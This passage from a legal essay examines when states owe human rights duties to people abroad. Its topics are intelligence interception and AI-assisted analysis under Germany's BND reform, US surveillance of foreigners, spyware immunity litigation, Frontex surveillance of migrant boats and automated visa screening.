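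In October 2024 the Constitutional Court found other parts of the interception rules unconstitutional and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to correct them, according to Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German section of Reporters Without Borders. The Bundestag adopted a much larger reform on 13 November 2026, by 308 votes to 190 with 71 abstentions, according to its *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The reform allows the BND to intervene as well as observe, for instance by shutting down the servers of a foreign state's hackers.

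Hausding (2026) reported in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* that, during the first reading in September, the minister responsible for the BND said the Control Council would take over oversight of the intelligence services and thereby strengthen it. Schantz, commenting on the July draft, regretted that the federal data protection commissioner would lose her role, arguing that the Council lacks her office's technical expertise.

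He also thought the draft's new limit on interception was close to meaningless. The draft lowered the share of traffic the BND may monitor from 30% to 15%, but measured that share against the *capacity* of all telecommunications networks. If cables that could carry 100 units of data actually carry 12, the BND could copy everything on them and stay within the limit. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so some of his criticisms may no longer apply.

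### Does software examine a message?

*Big Brother Watch* assumed that computers search messages and analysts examine them. Machine learning makes this division hard to maintain. After an agency intercepts a researcher's emails, one program can discard the obvious junk and another can translate the rest. A third can score how closely the emails resemble messages from a known group of hackers, and a language model can summarize a month of correspondence in a paragraph. No one reads anything unless the score is high, and even then an analyst may read only the summary.

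Agencies disclose little about which of these tools they use. The German reform is unusual in setting out some uses in law. According to Schantz, the July draft let the BND use AI, including systems that continue to learn, to profile people's behaviour and personality and assess the threat they pose. *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026), a preprint from August, describes a shift towards keeping data and using machines to help discover what is in it, and notes that there was no evidence yet on how well the AI would perform.

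Whether a person or a program reads the communications hardly matters for jurisdiction. In the Strasbourg judgment, the court counted searching, which computers already did, as part of the main interference. An agency that replaced all its analysts with software in Britain would still be interfering with privacy there.

The question matters more for the safeguards, which the Court expects to be stronger as the process becomes more intrusive. It seems best to say that software examines a message when it produces information about a person that the agency keeps or acts on. A high score may put someone under closer surveillance before any official has read a word he wrote. One can argue that a person's secrets remain secret until another person learns them, and that nobody objects to a spam filter "reading" every email. The German Constitutional Court accepted a limited version of this idea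 in 1999, when it held that there is no interference if equipment picks up a call unintentionally and immediately discards it without a trace. But software that summarises messages for an intelligence file serves the state, unlike a spam filter, which serves the recipient.

On that view, the existing safeguards need changes, because the Court designed them for selectors. A judge can review a list of selector categories, such as phone numbers and email addresses, but a model trained on examples has no such list. An application for a warrant would instead have to explain what the model is meant to find, which data trained it and how often it is wrong. An analyst could also easily avoid the rule about selectors linked to individuals by asking the software for everyone who writes like a man whose name the analyst may not enter.

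Error rates matter because the volumes are so large. Suppose a model scans 100 million messages a day, of which 100 are relevant. If it flags 99 of the relevant messages and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it produces about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged message in a thousand is relevant. Analysts could not read them all, so the agency would be tempted to let a second program sort the results.

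Schantz found that the draft did little to address such errors. The draft required spot checks, but no particular review by the Control Council and no human check of the finished analysis. Lawyers would test the systems before use, though he thought technical experts should. He suggested requiring staff to record why they found an AI analysis plausible, since people tend to trust a computer's answer too readily.

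One provision went further and allowed software to decide by itself whether a cyberattack was under way and to respond by deleting or diverting data. The government argued that this was technically necessary where no other defence would work. Schantz called it irresponsible, because attackers often work through other people's computers and an automatic response might hit a hospital. Sonja Eichwede, a member of the governing Social Democrats, told the Bundestag that someone would check all active measures and intrusions into IT systems in advance. But if software launched a response by itself, an overseer could approve only the system's general design, not the decision to hit a particular computer.

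### American rules on foreigners

American constitutional law gives foreigners abroad almost no protection from surveillance. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American drug agents searched the Mexican homes of a Mexican citizen whom the United States was prosecuting. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, did not apply, because it protects the people of the United States and because any violation would have taken place in Mexico, when the agents searched the homes.

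In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court treated interception inside the United States no differently from interception abroad. The case involved Section 702, a law that lets the government compel American internet companies to hand over foreigners' communications. The court said that a conversation takes place where the person under surveillance is, "regardless of the location of the means used to intercept it". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rejected much the same argument from the British government.

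Three years earlier, the same American appeals court had placed the intrusion elsewhere, in a case where prosecutors wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. The judges held that the invasion of the customer's privacy would happen where Microsoft accessed the emails. Congress then changed the law, and the Supreme Court set the ruling aside because there was nothing left to decide. The Microsoft case concerned a statute, not the constitution, but the contrast shows that the technology does not determine where an intrusion takes place.

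The Strasbourg reasoning would not persuade the United States to apply the ICCPR either. The United States reads the Covenant as protecting only people who are on American territory, so the location of the computers makes no difference. *Human Rights Treaties and Foreign Surveillance* (Milanovic, 2015) describes how the United States joined a UN resolution on digital privacy in 2013 while stating that it understood the text to be consistent with its longstanding views on the treaty.

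Europeans have obtained some protection through trade instead. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose privacy protection is not essentially equivalent to its own. The EU's top court struck down transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020. In the 2020 case, it objected that Europeans could not challenge Section 702 surveillance before an independent court. As Uren (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702*, President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which requires intelligence agencies to consider everyone's privacy, including foreigners', and to collect only what is necessary and proportionate for an approved priority. The order bans surveillance meant to suppress dissent or steal trade secrets for American companies. It also led to the Data Protection Review Court, an executive body whose decisions bind the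 agencies. The latest official report Uren found recorded one European complaint, in 2024.

The arrangement still rested on the order in the summer of 2026, but supervision had weakened. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the board that oversees the review court, which left the board unable to take formal decisions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* records that an appeals court suspended a ruling against the dismissals in July 2025 because it thought the government would probably win. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could also dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who brought down the two earlier arrangements, concludes that no American executive authority can now be independent,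 but IAPP's *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* argues that the review court survives the ruling.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that the review court lacks independence, but the EU's General Court rejected his challenge on 3 September 2025, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports. The National Law Review notes that the judges appear to have assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, before the dismissals. Latombe has appealed. According to Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the European Commission is unlikely to withdraw its approval of the arrangement, but the EU's top court could strike it down.

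Even if the arrangement survives, its protection is fragile, because a president can revoke an executive order. The review court also accepts complaints only from countries and regional organisations that the attorney general has designated, so a Yemeni whose messages had led to a drone strike could not use it, although Mr Guarnieri could from Berlin.

### Foreign spyware and state immunity

People spied on by a foreign state may prefer to sue at home, but states are generally immune from each other's courts. The UK Supreme Court considered an exception to this immunity in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026). Here, jurisdiction means a court's power to hear the case, not the link that human rights treaties require.

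Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed are Bahraini activists who have lived in Britain since 1973 and 2006 respectively. They allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with spyware from about September 2011, and that they suffered psychiatric harm when they found out in 2014. British law removes a foreign state's immunity from claims for personal injury "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain answered that its agents had probably been outside Britain, using a server in Bahrain.

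On 27 July 2026 the court rejected Bahrain's claim to immunity by three votes to two. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, wherever the hacker is. The statute requires a harmful act in the country but does not require the person responsible to be there. The judges added that a foreign state that causes an explosion in Britain infringes British sovereignty just as much if it uses a drone controlled from abroad.

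Lord Leggatt disagreed. He thought that an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, and only the effects occur in Britain. He also found no example of a state denying immunity when the foreign agent was outside its territory. Lord Burrows dissented too, mainly because he thought the statute should follow a European treaty that requires the agent to be present.

Leggatt had already disagreed with Lord Lloyd-Jones, who co-wrote the majority judgment, about shootings in Iraq, when Leggatt wanted to extend human rights duties abroad and Lloyd-Jones did not. If a human rights court adopted Leggatt's view of hacking, a British agent who hacked a phone in Berlin would be acting in Britain, which would help the phone's owner to claim that the break-in fell within Britain's territorial jurisdiction. The majority's view places at least one act in Germany, which would make that claim harder,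 although the majority did not rule out that a hacker might also act where he sits. The court was interpreting a statute on immunity, so its answer does not settle the human rights question.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Professor Philippa Webb KC represents claimants in landmark Supreme Court spyware case* calls the ruling the first by a leading national court to deny a foreign state immunity from spyware claims. The two men still have to prove their allegations, because the court decided the appeal on assumed facts. Lawfare reports that another claimant, Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in Britain, won in the High Court in 2026 over the Pegasus spyware on his phone, after Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case.

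The exception covers only death, personal injury and property damage, so a person in Britain who is angry about the surveillance but was not made ill by it has no claim under it. Even a claimant who wins may not be paid, because British law separately protects most of a foreign state's property from seizure.

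## Aerial surveillance and returns of migrants in the Mediterranean

On 6 May 2009, Italian coastguard and customs police ships stopped three boats carrying about 200 people from Libya towards Italy. The crews moved the passengers onto Italian military ships, took them to Tripoli and handed them to the Libyan authorities, without finding out who they were or whether they wanted asylum. Eleven Somali and thirteen Eritrean passengers complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

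In *Hirsi Jamaa and Others v. Italy* (2012), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that people picked up by Italian ships on the high seas were under Italy's "continuous and exclusive" control from the moment they came aboard until the handover. Italy had argued that it had only rescued them and had exercised little control over them. The Court's guide to Article 1 explains that a ship on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and that the crews were all Italian servicemen. The Court found that Italy had violated the ban on *refoulement*, which means sending people to a place where they risk torture or similar treatment, and the ban on expelling foreigners collectively.

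The flag rule extends even to cruise ships. In *Mansouri v. Italy* (2025), a Tunisian man complained that he had been locked in a cabin of an Italian cruise ship for a seven-day voyage after border police refused him entry. The Grand Chamber thought Italy clearly had jurisdiction, since the ship was Italian and its captain was carrying out an official order. But the rule does not help people who never board a state's ships, so after 2012 governments that wanted fewer arrivals had a reason to avoid taking anyone aboard. The same rule applies to aircraft, but it covers the people on board, so it does not help people observed by an unmanned drone.

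### From ships to aircraft

Under the law of the sea, states must help people in distress. Coastal states divide the sea into search and rescue regions, each with a centre that coordinates rescues, and a rescue ends only when the survivors reach a place of safety. These rules do not fit well with human rights treaties. Lewis and Galani (2025), in *Addressing the Challenges of Applying Human Rights Law at Sea*, explain that human rights law developed assuming that one state governs each place, but no state governs the high seas. They quote the lawyer Malcolm Evans, who told a British parliamentary committee that the UN's law of the sea convention contains far more about protecting fish than people.

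Libyan patrol boats take the people they intercept back to Libya, where many migrants have suffered detention and abuse. *The Exercise of State Power over Migrants at Sea* (Papachristodoulou, 2024) describes how the EU came to support these interceptions. Operation Sophia, a naval mission that began in 2015 to disrupt smuggling, started training the Libyan coast guard in 2016. It lacked ships, and by the time another mission replaced it in 2020, it mainly trained Libyans and monitored the sea.

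Frontex, the EU's border agency, also watches from the air. It charters aircraft from private companies and since 2021 has flown a large drone from Malta. The chartered aircraft send video to a situation centre in Warsaw, where staff decide whom to tell about a boat. Sometimes they tell the Libyan coast guard, which intercepted 24,684 people in 2022.

Papachristodoulou cites an analysis that found more Libyan interceptions on days when Frontex's aircraft flew longer, as one would expect if the flights help the Libyans find boats. However, calm weather could explain part of the correlation, because it suits both small boats and aircraft.

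Surveillance can also bring help, but only if someone acts on it. On 13 June 2023 a Frontex aircraft spotted the *Adriana*, a badly overcrowded trawler, off Pylos in Greece. Frontex offered four times to send more flights, but the Greek authorities did not answer. After the sighting, the authorities had more than twelve hours to get people off before the trawler sank that night. About 750 people were on board, of whom 104 survived. The Mediterranean is one of the most closely watched seas, but the International Organization for Migration recorded at least 3,041 missing migrants there in 2023, up from 2,411 the year before.

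### Software that finds and follows boats

Frontex runs EUROSUR, a surveillance network that the EU set up in 2013. It combines satellite images with ships' own position reports and other data, and one of its official aims is to help save migrants' lives. Frontex says the network includes automated detection and tracking of vessels, and software that looks for anomalies and predicts where a vessel will be.

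These systems generally start with a satellite radar image, in which a program marks every bright spot that could be a vessel. The program then removes the spots that match the signals larger ships have to broadcast. For each remaining spot, it estimates a course and predicts where an aircraft should look. The aircraft's camera may show how many people are on board, whether the engine is running and whether anyone has a life jacket. Rubber and wooden boats reflect radar poorly, so the satellite may miss the boats most likely to sink.

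The EU has also funded a more ambitious research project, NESTOR, which combined 360-degree cameras, three-dimensional radar, an unmanned underwater vehicle, radio signal analysis and mixed-reality glasses. Its main purpose was to detect irregular migration and human trafficking well beyond the border. The project is not evidence that any coast guard uses the complete system.

These descriptions are about finding and following boats. They do not show software deciding whom to alert, and in Papachristodoulou's account the staff in Warsaw decide that. But software can influence their decision. If it labels a boat as suspected smuggling, an officer may think first of the police or the Libyan coast guard, whereas a warning that the boat is sinking should lead the officer to call every ship nearby.

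### The shipwreck of October 2013

On 11 October 2013 a fishing boat with more than 400 people on board, most of them Syrians, was taking on water south of Lampedusa after another boat had fired on it. The fishing boat was in international waters, closer to Italy than to Malta but inside Malta's search and rescue region. Passengers repeatedly phoned the rescue coordination centre in Rome, which passed the case to Malta and told them to call Malta instead. An Italian navy ship, the *Libra*, was about an hour away but arrived only after the boat had capsized. More than 200 people died, about 60 of them children.

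In January 2021, the Human Rights Committee published its views on *A.S. and Others v. Italy*, a complaint by four people who had lost relatives. It applied its impact test from General Comment 36 and found that the people on the boat had been within Italy's jurisdiction, although the boat was neither Italian nor in Italian waters. Völkerrechtsblog's *The End of ‘Contactless Control’ or the Time to Overcome Jurisdictional Constraints?* (2025) quotes the central idea, a "special relationship of dependency" between those on board and Italy.

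The Committee based this relationship partly on the facts that the passengers had first contacted Rome, the *Libra* was close by, and the Rome centre had stayed involved after passing on the case. It also relied on Italy's duties under the law of the sea to respond reasonably to distress calls and cooperate with other rescuers. In light of those duties, Italy could foresee how its decisions would affect the people on board. The Committee found that Italy had violated their right to life by failing to respond promptly.

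The survivors had also complained about Malta, which had accepted responsibility for coordinating the rescue. The Committee thought that Malta had jurisdiction too, and on this approach two states can owe duties to the same people on a sinking boat. But it rejected the complaint against Malta because the survivors had not first gone to the Maltese courts.

Three members, Yuval Shany, Christof Heyns and Photini Pazartzis, disagreed with the majority about Italy. They argued that the majority had confused actual control with the potential for control that a state has when it is close by and has the right equipment. They also worried that the majority's approach would upset the division of responsibilities in the law of the sea. Shany had helped to draft General Comment 36, so he was not opposed to a broad test.

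Their distinction is important because a state with enough drones could potentially help almost anyone in the Mediterranean. Italy, however, had taken the calls, and its answers affected how the passengers used the few hours they had left. The Committee's reliance on maritime duties is less satisfying, because it used one duty to help prove the link needed for another. But this reliance does limit the test, since a state with no duty to respond would be harder to include.

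A boat that a drone has only spotted is a harder case, because the people on board may not have called anyone or know that anyone has seen them. They might still depend on the state that saw them if no one else knows where they are, but the Committee has not had to decide that.

### A rescue coordinated partly from Rome

On the night of 5 to 6 November 2017, about 150 people left Libya in a rubber dinghy. The Rome centre received their distress call early in the morning, when they were 33 nautical miles from the Libyan coast. According to *Disneyland Strasbourg* (Spijkerboer, 2025), Rome asked all nearby vessels to intervene and asked the Libyan centre in Tripoli to take over coordination. As a result, a Libyan patrol boat, the *Ras Jadir*, competed with the *Sea-Watch 3*, a rescue organisation's ship.

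Seventeen people complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the *Ras Jadir* had created swells in which people drowned, and that its crew had handed out no life jackets and had beaten survivors with ropes. An Italian navy helicopter, a French warship and an EU military aircraft reached the scene but took no part in the rescue. Newsday puts the death toll at 20 and says about 45 survivors reported being taken to a detention centre in Tripoli. The *Sea-Watch 3* brought most of the applicants to Italy, but two ended up in a Libyan camp, where they say they were abused, and later returned to Nigeria.

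In *S.S. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court decided that Italy had no jurisdiction over any of the applicants. Queen Mary University of London's *Seminal case on 'pullback' policy*, which presents the applicants' side, says the decision was unanimous. Because the ruling was on admissibility, the applicants could not ask the Grand Chamber to reconsider it.

The applicants argued that Italy had in practice controlled what the Libyan authorities did in that part of the sea. The judges found that Italy's naval presence was too small for effective control of the area, and that its money and technical help had not made the Libyan authorities dependent on it. They also found that Italy had not taken over Libya's public powers over migration, and that a search and rescue region is not a state's territory.

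The judges then considered authority and control over persons. None of the ships involved was Italian, and the judges found nothing to suggest that Rome could control or influence the crew of the *Ras Jadir*. Rome had alerted other ships and centres because maritime law required it to, and this did not create a jurisdictional link with the people in the water. The Court warned that states might be reluctant to meet their rescue obligations if answering a distress call were enough to give them duties under the Convention towards the people in distress.

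In its *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights was evidently uneasy about the result. It warned of lawless areas and noted that the EU encourages states to outsource migration control. It stressed that other rules still applied, including those on rescue, refugees and state responsibility, but that it had no power to enforce them.

Allinson, in *ECtHR clears Italy of responsibility in 2017 Libya pullbacks and deaths*, objects that the judges confused control over the applicants with control over the Libyan crew of the *Ras Jadir*. This is a good point, because Article 1 concerns the link between a state and the victim. Italy might have had power over where the applicants ended up without being able to give the crew orders. Völkerrechtsblog's *Judging a Ghost* (2025) suggests that the real obstacle was that the Court would have had to judge the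 conduct of Libya, which was absent from the case.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that the Court could have followed *A.S. v. Italy*. The two rulings conflict, since the Committee counted the duty to answer a distress call as part of the link, while the Court held that fulfilling that duty does not create one. But the facts differed. In 2013 Rome referred the callers to another country and held back a nearby ship. In 2017 it alerted everyone in the area at once, and the complaint was about whom it had asked to take charge.

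For that reason, EU Law Analysis' *A sound legal argument but wrong medium* (2025) considers this the wrong test case and points to a May 2017 incident in which Italian control was clearer. That seems right, because Rome's general alert had given the *Sea-Watch 3* a chance to reach the dinghy, so it is hard to say that Rome chose Libya for the applicants. But the Court's reasoning would also protect a state that alerted only the Libyans.

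### Two claims against Frontex

Victims cannot sue Frontex in Strasbourg, because the EU has not joined the European Convention. They can claim damages from the agency in the EU's courts in Luxembourg. These claims do not depend on the jurisdiction test, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no equivalent of the Convention's Article 1 and binds the EU's agencies wherever they act.

Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos on 28 April 2020 with 21 other asylum seekers. By his account, police took their phones, drove them back to the beach and put them to sea on a raft without an engine. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. He says a private surveillance aircraft operated by Frontex, apparently carrying a camera, flew over them twice. He is seeking €500,000 in compensation.

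The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed Hamoudi's claim in December 2023 because he had not conclusively proved that he was present at the pushback. The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that decision in *Hamoudi v Frontex* on 18 December 2025. The judges reasoned that people in a pushback can seldom collect evidence, especially if officials have taken their phones, while Frontex had two operations in the area and was likely to have relevant information. Requiring conclusive proof from the victims could make the agency immune in practice.

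A victim now needs only *prima facie* evidence, meaning an account detailed, specific and consistent enough to be credible at first sight. Mr Hamoudi's statement met that standard, and an article by the investigative group Bellingcat supported it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that the General Court must therefore investigate, including by obtaining relevant information from Frontex. Frontex had said it knew of no such incident, but the judges found that, given its duties and the information it must have had, it could not plead ignorance without further explanation.

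The second case concerns a Syrian Kurdish family of six who arrived on the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016 and said they wanted asylum. A few days later, Greece and Frontex took them to Türkiye in a joint operation. The General Court rejected their claim in 2023, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025) reports that the higher court largely set that judgment aside. EMN Belgium's *Court of Justice clarifies Frontex's obligations in joint return operations* explains that Frontex must check that an enforceable return decision exists for each person it helps to remove. Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown* argues that the judges thereby stopped treating Frontex as a "mere executor" of other authorities' decisions.

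Neither claimant has won damages through these rulings. The judges sent both cases back to the General Court, where the claimants still have to prove a sufficiently serious breach, actual damage and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. But the rulings make it harder for Frontex to shift responsibility onto a member state. Under EU law, Frontex and national authorities share responsibility for managing the borders, and Frontex is fully responsible for its own decisions.

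If Frontex staff in Warsaw choose to send a boat's position to Tripoli, that seems to be Frontex's own decision, even if a member state asked for the surveillance flight. Survivors would still struggle to prove causation, because Frontex could answer that a Libyan crew decided what to do with the information. They would have a better case if records showed that the crew found the boat only because of the message.

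*On Frontex's Operational Powers, Allocation of Responsibility for Fundamental Rights Violations* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) discusses these rulings together with *S.S. v. Italy* as examples of fragmented justice. The fragmentation burdens victims, who after a joint operation may have to sue Frontex in Luxembourg and the member state first in its own courts and then in Strasbourg. They have no European court in which to sue Libya.

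### Is knowledge a form of control?

Papachristodoulou thinks surveillance can amount to control. She argues that it makes boats visible and therefore governable, since a state that knows where people are can influence what happens to them. She thinks a state with that power should owe them human rights duties, even if no official touches them.

The argument is more convincing if it depends on what a state does with its knowledge. Suppose a drone finds a dinghy 50 miles off Libya, with a merchant ship two hours away and a Libyan patrol boat three hours away. If the operators alert both, the merchant ship will probably arrive first and may take the passengers to Europe. If they alert only the patrol boat, it will almost certainly take the passengers back to Libya. The passengers cannot outrun the patrol boat and may not know that anyone has seen them, so the operators' choice largely determines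 where they end up.

The European Court's case law leaves little room for this argument. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), a climate case, the Grand Chamber held that jurisdiction abroad requires control over the person, not just the person's interests, except in its cases on intentional killing. The Court repeated in a case about visa applications at an embassy that an effect abroad is not enough to establish jurisdiction.

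The one promising precedent for extending jurisdiction to drone surveillance at sea is *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024). French police had used a server in France to hack phones in other countries, and the European Court of Human Rights held that users in Britain came within French jurisdiction. A drone operator also acts from the state's own territory. However, the French police copied the data themselves, whereas at sea a patrol boat's crew, rather than the drone operator, directly causes the harm.

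The practical objection is that if seeing a boat created human rights duties, a government could avoid them by flying fewer drones, and more people might drown unseen. The Court gave a similar reason in *S.S. v. Italy*. There is some evidence that agencies behave this way. Mr Hamoudi told the Court of Justice that, according to a report by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, Frontex had moved aircraft to avoid witnessing incidents in the Aegean. Frontex called the report irrelevant to his claim, and the judges made no finding about the allegation.

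But the allegation also weakens the objection it supports because, if it is true, an agency was already avoiding sightings even without a rule that seeing people brings them within a state's jurisdiction. States also have other reasons to keep watching, such as smuggling, illegal fishing and border control. And the existing rule creates a bad incentive too. Since *Hirsi Jamaa*, a state that takes people aboard owes them the full protection against refoulement, while one that watches and alerts the Libyan authorities may owe them nothing under the Convention.

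A duty that arose from a state's choice of whom to alert would discourage surveillance less than one that arose from every sighting. A state could largely meet it by sending the boat's position to all suitable ships nearby, as Rome did in 2017, and by not putting a Libyan vessel in charge if a safer one was available. These steps would cost little compared with running a fleet of drones. The duty would not make the state responsible for everyone its cameras recorded, which was the dissenters' fear in *A.S. v. Italy*. But it would not cover a state that saw a sinking boat and told nobody, because that state would not have chosen between rescuers. The Committee's idea of dependency works better for that case.

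Automated detection makes it harder to decide what a state knew. Software may flag a dinghy and record its position, but no officer opens the alert until the boat has sunk. It would be odd if the state could then say that it had not known. The Court of Justice did not let Frontex rely on ignorance of an incident in an area where it was operating, and a stored alert would be much more specific than the information the judges assumed Frontex had.

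An agency could still limit what it knows by, for example, setting the software to ignore vessels under ten metres, or to estimate a boat's course but not whether it is overloaded. The logs would then contain no warning for investigators to find. A court would have to ask why the agency chose those settings and what the same cameras would have shown with ordinary settings.

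## Automated screening of visa applicants abroad

Visa applicants often depend on the decision of a distant official they have never met. On 22 August 2016, a couple from Aleppo took one of their two children to the Belgian embassy in Beirut and applied for short-stay visas for the whole family on humanitarian grounds. Bombing had destroyed their house, and a Belgian family had offered them somewhere to live. The couple said they would claim asylum in Belgium.

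Belgium's Aliens Office, which decides visa applications, refused the family three times. The appeals board suspended each refusal, and the third time it also ordered the government to issue visas or travel papers within 48 hours. The government did not comply, even after a court of appeal set a penalty of €1,000 a day for each applicant. In June 2017 another division of that court held that the order no longer had any effect, because the family had never applied to annul the first refusals.

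### M.N. v. Belgium

In *M.N. and Others v Belgium* (2020), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by a majority that a family had not been within Belgian jurisdiction when Belgium refused them visas. It therefore did not consider whether the refusals had exposed them to torture or similar treatment.

The judges accepted that Belgium had exercised a public power by ruling on who could enter its territory. But they held, citing *Banković*, that a decision does not create jurisdiction merely because it affects someone abroad. They found that Belgium had no authority or control over the family. The parents and children were not Belgian, had never been to Belgium and had no family or private life there. They had chosen to go to the embassy and were free to leave.

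The Court found it irrelevant that the embassy had served only as a "letter box" for decisions made in Belgium. Eleven other governments had argued that because an online or postal application creates no jurisdiction, an application in person should not either. On the Court's reasoning, someone who applies online and never meets an official is in no better position than the family in Beirut.

The family's best argument was that Belgium had full and exclusive authority over entry to its territory, which gave it a lot of power over people whose safety depended on getting in. The Court was more worried that, if it accepted this argument, anyone in the world could bring themselves within a state's jurisdiction by applying for a visa, and states might then have an unlimited duty to admit people at risk of ill-treatment. Baumgärtel (2020) called the outcome "above all expected".

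This worry is a good reason not to create a duty to admit everyone at risk. It is a weaker reason to exclude narrower duties, such as a duty not to let software mark down applicants because of their religion, since these would not give anyone a right to enter. The Court could have drawn that distinction, because *Al-Skeini* had allowed rights to be tailored, but it did not need to, as the family complained about the refusal itself.

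Some other applicants may still be able to establish jurisdiction under the decision. If a man's wife already lives in Belgium, their existing family life can create the jurisdictional link, and the Court has examined such cases without treating them as extraterritorial. The Court also left open whether Belgium had jurisdiction over the family for the court proceedings in Belgium.

The Human Rights Committee's impact test would probably not have helped the family much. A return to Aleppo might have been foreseeable, but the danger there came from the people bombing the city, so it would be hard to call the visa refusal a direct cause of death.

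### Control over a person and effects on her interests

Fatima Al Hashimi was born in the United Arab Emirates in 1981 and has always lived there. She is a Somali national who has never been to Somalia. Her mother, who was born in Aden when it was a British colony, became a British Overseas Citizen. Under the law in force when Ms Al Hashimi was born, only fathers could pass on the relevant citizenship by descent, and later reforms did not correct this for people in her position. In June 2024, the Home Office refused to register her as a British Overseas Citizen.

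She asked the English courts to declare the legislation incompatible with the Convention's ban on discrimination, read with the right to private life. In *R (Al Hashimi) v. Home Secretary* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that she was outside British jurisdiction. As Howarth explains, the judges distinguished controlling a person from affecting that person's interests. The status would have served her interests by improving her job prospects, making travel easier and letting her ask for British consular help, but refusing it gave Britain no control over her.

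Lord Justice Newey added that the home secretary had not purported to exercise authority over Ms Al Hashimi by refusing her and that "she did the opposite". This seems at odds with the statement in *M.N.* that deciding a visa application is an exercise of public power. The two statements are compatible if the power is over the border or the citizenship register rather than over the person. But people whose lives have been changed by a refusal may find that distinction weak.

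Al Hashimi's lawyers relied on *H.F. v. France* (2022), in which the European Court found that France had jurisdiction over its nationals in Syrian camps, but only for their right to enter France. Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal rejects Al Hashimi's human rights challenge* reports that Newey limited that ruling to the right of entry because of that right's special nature. A right to enter one's own country would be nearly useless if people could rely on it only after they had arrived, whereas a ban on discrimination is effective even if it applies only within the country.

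Lady Justice Andrews gave a separate reason, which was that Article 14 of the Convention bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. Ms Al Hashimi therefore first had to show that her private life fell within British jurisdiction, but she had always lived elsewhere. An applicant who suspects that a scoring program penalises her for her nationality faces the same obstacle.

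### The streaming tool, ETIAS and American vetting

Until August 2020, Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" that took information from visa applications and rated each applicant green, amber or red before an official looked at the case. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) spent a long time getting details of how it worked. According to Digital Freedom Fund (2020), they found that it categorised people by nationality and appeared to put some nationalities into the high-risk group automatically. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the claimants' barristers, says that officials treated applications with higher risk scores more sceptically and took longer to decide them.

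In a statement carried by EIN, a British immigration law information service, the campaigners also described a feedback loop. If the tool gives one nationality a high score, officials look harder at those applicants and refuse more of them. If the refusals count as evidence of risk, the nationality's score rises again, even though its members have done nothing new.

JCWI, a British organisation rather than an applicant abroad, sued under the Equality Act 2010, a domestic statute. This sensibly avoided the obstacle that later defeated Ms Al Hashimi. The government dropped the tool before any judgment. According to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, the government's lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations. The Equality Act is only a partial substitute for the Convention, because it lets ministers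 authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration decisions.

*Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated that neither the old tool nor its replacement used AI. The replacement routes applications by complexity, and *An inspection of overstayers* records the Home Office's position that it is not a decision-making tool. Both statements may be true, but a simple table of nationalities and scores can still produce the feedback loop if staff update it from past refusals, and a label can influence an official who is free to ignore it.

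The EU plans to screen many more people through ETIAS, a travel authorisation system for travellers who do not need a visa. The Government of the Netherlands says it will cover travellers from 59 countries, and an authorisation will last up to three years. ETIAS has not started. *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. In mid-October, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that the application portal was not open.

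Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, an application will go through these steps:

1. The traveller fills in an online form, which asks about education, occupation and past convictions, among other things.
2. The system compares the answers with police and border databases and a watchlist.
3. It also applies screening rules, which compare the traveller's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation with indicators of security, migration or epidemic risk.
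4. If nothing matches, the system grants the authorisation automatically.
5. If something matches, staff at Frontex check that the match is genuine and pass the case to a national office, which decides.

The regulation forbids the national office to refuse someone automatically for matching a risk indicator and requires it to assess each case individually. A program can therefore admit a traveller by itself but cannot refuse one. This seems better than the reverse, although the official who decides will know that the program flagged the applicant.

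American vetting intrudes further on applicants' private lives. Since 2019 most visa applicants have had to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and that December it extended the instruction to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families. The same month, the border agency proposed requiring visa-free travellers to provide social media details too. The government has published little about how much of this review is automated.

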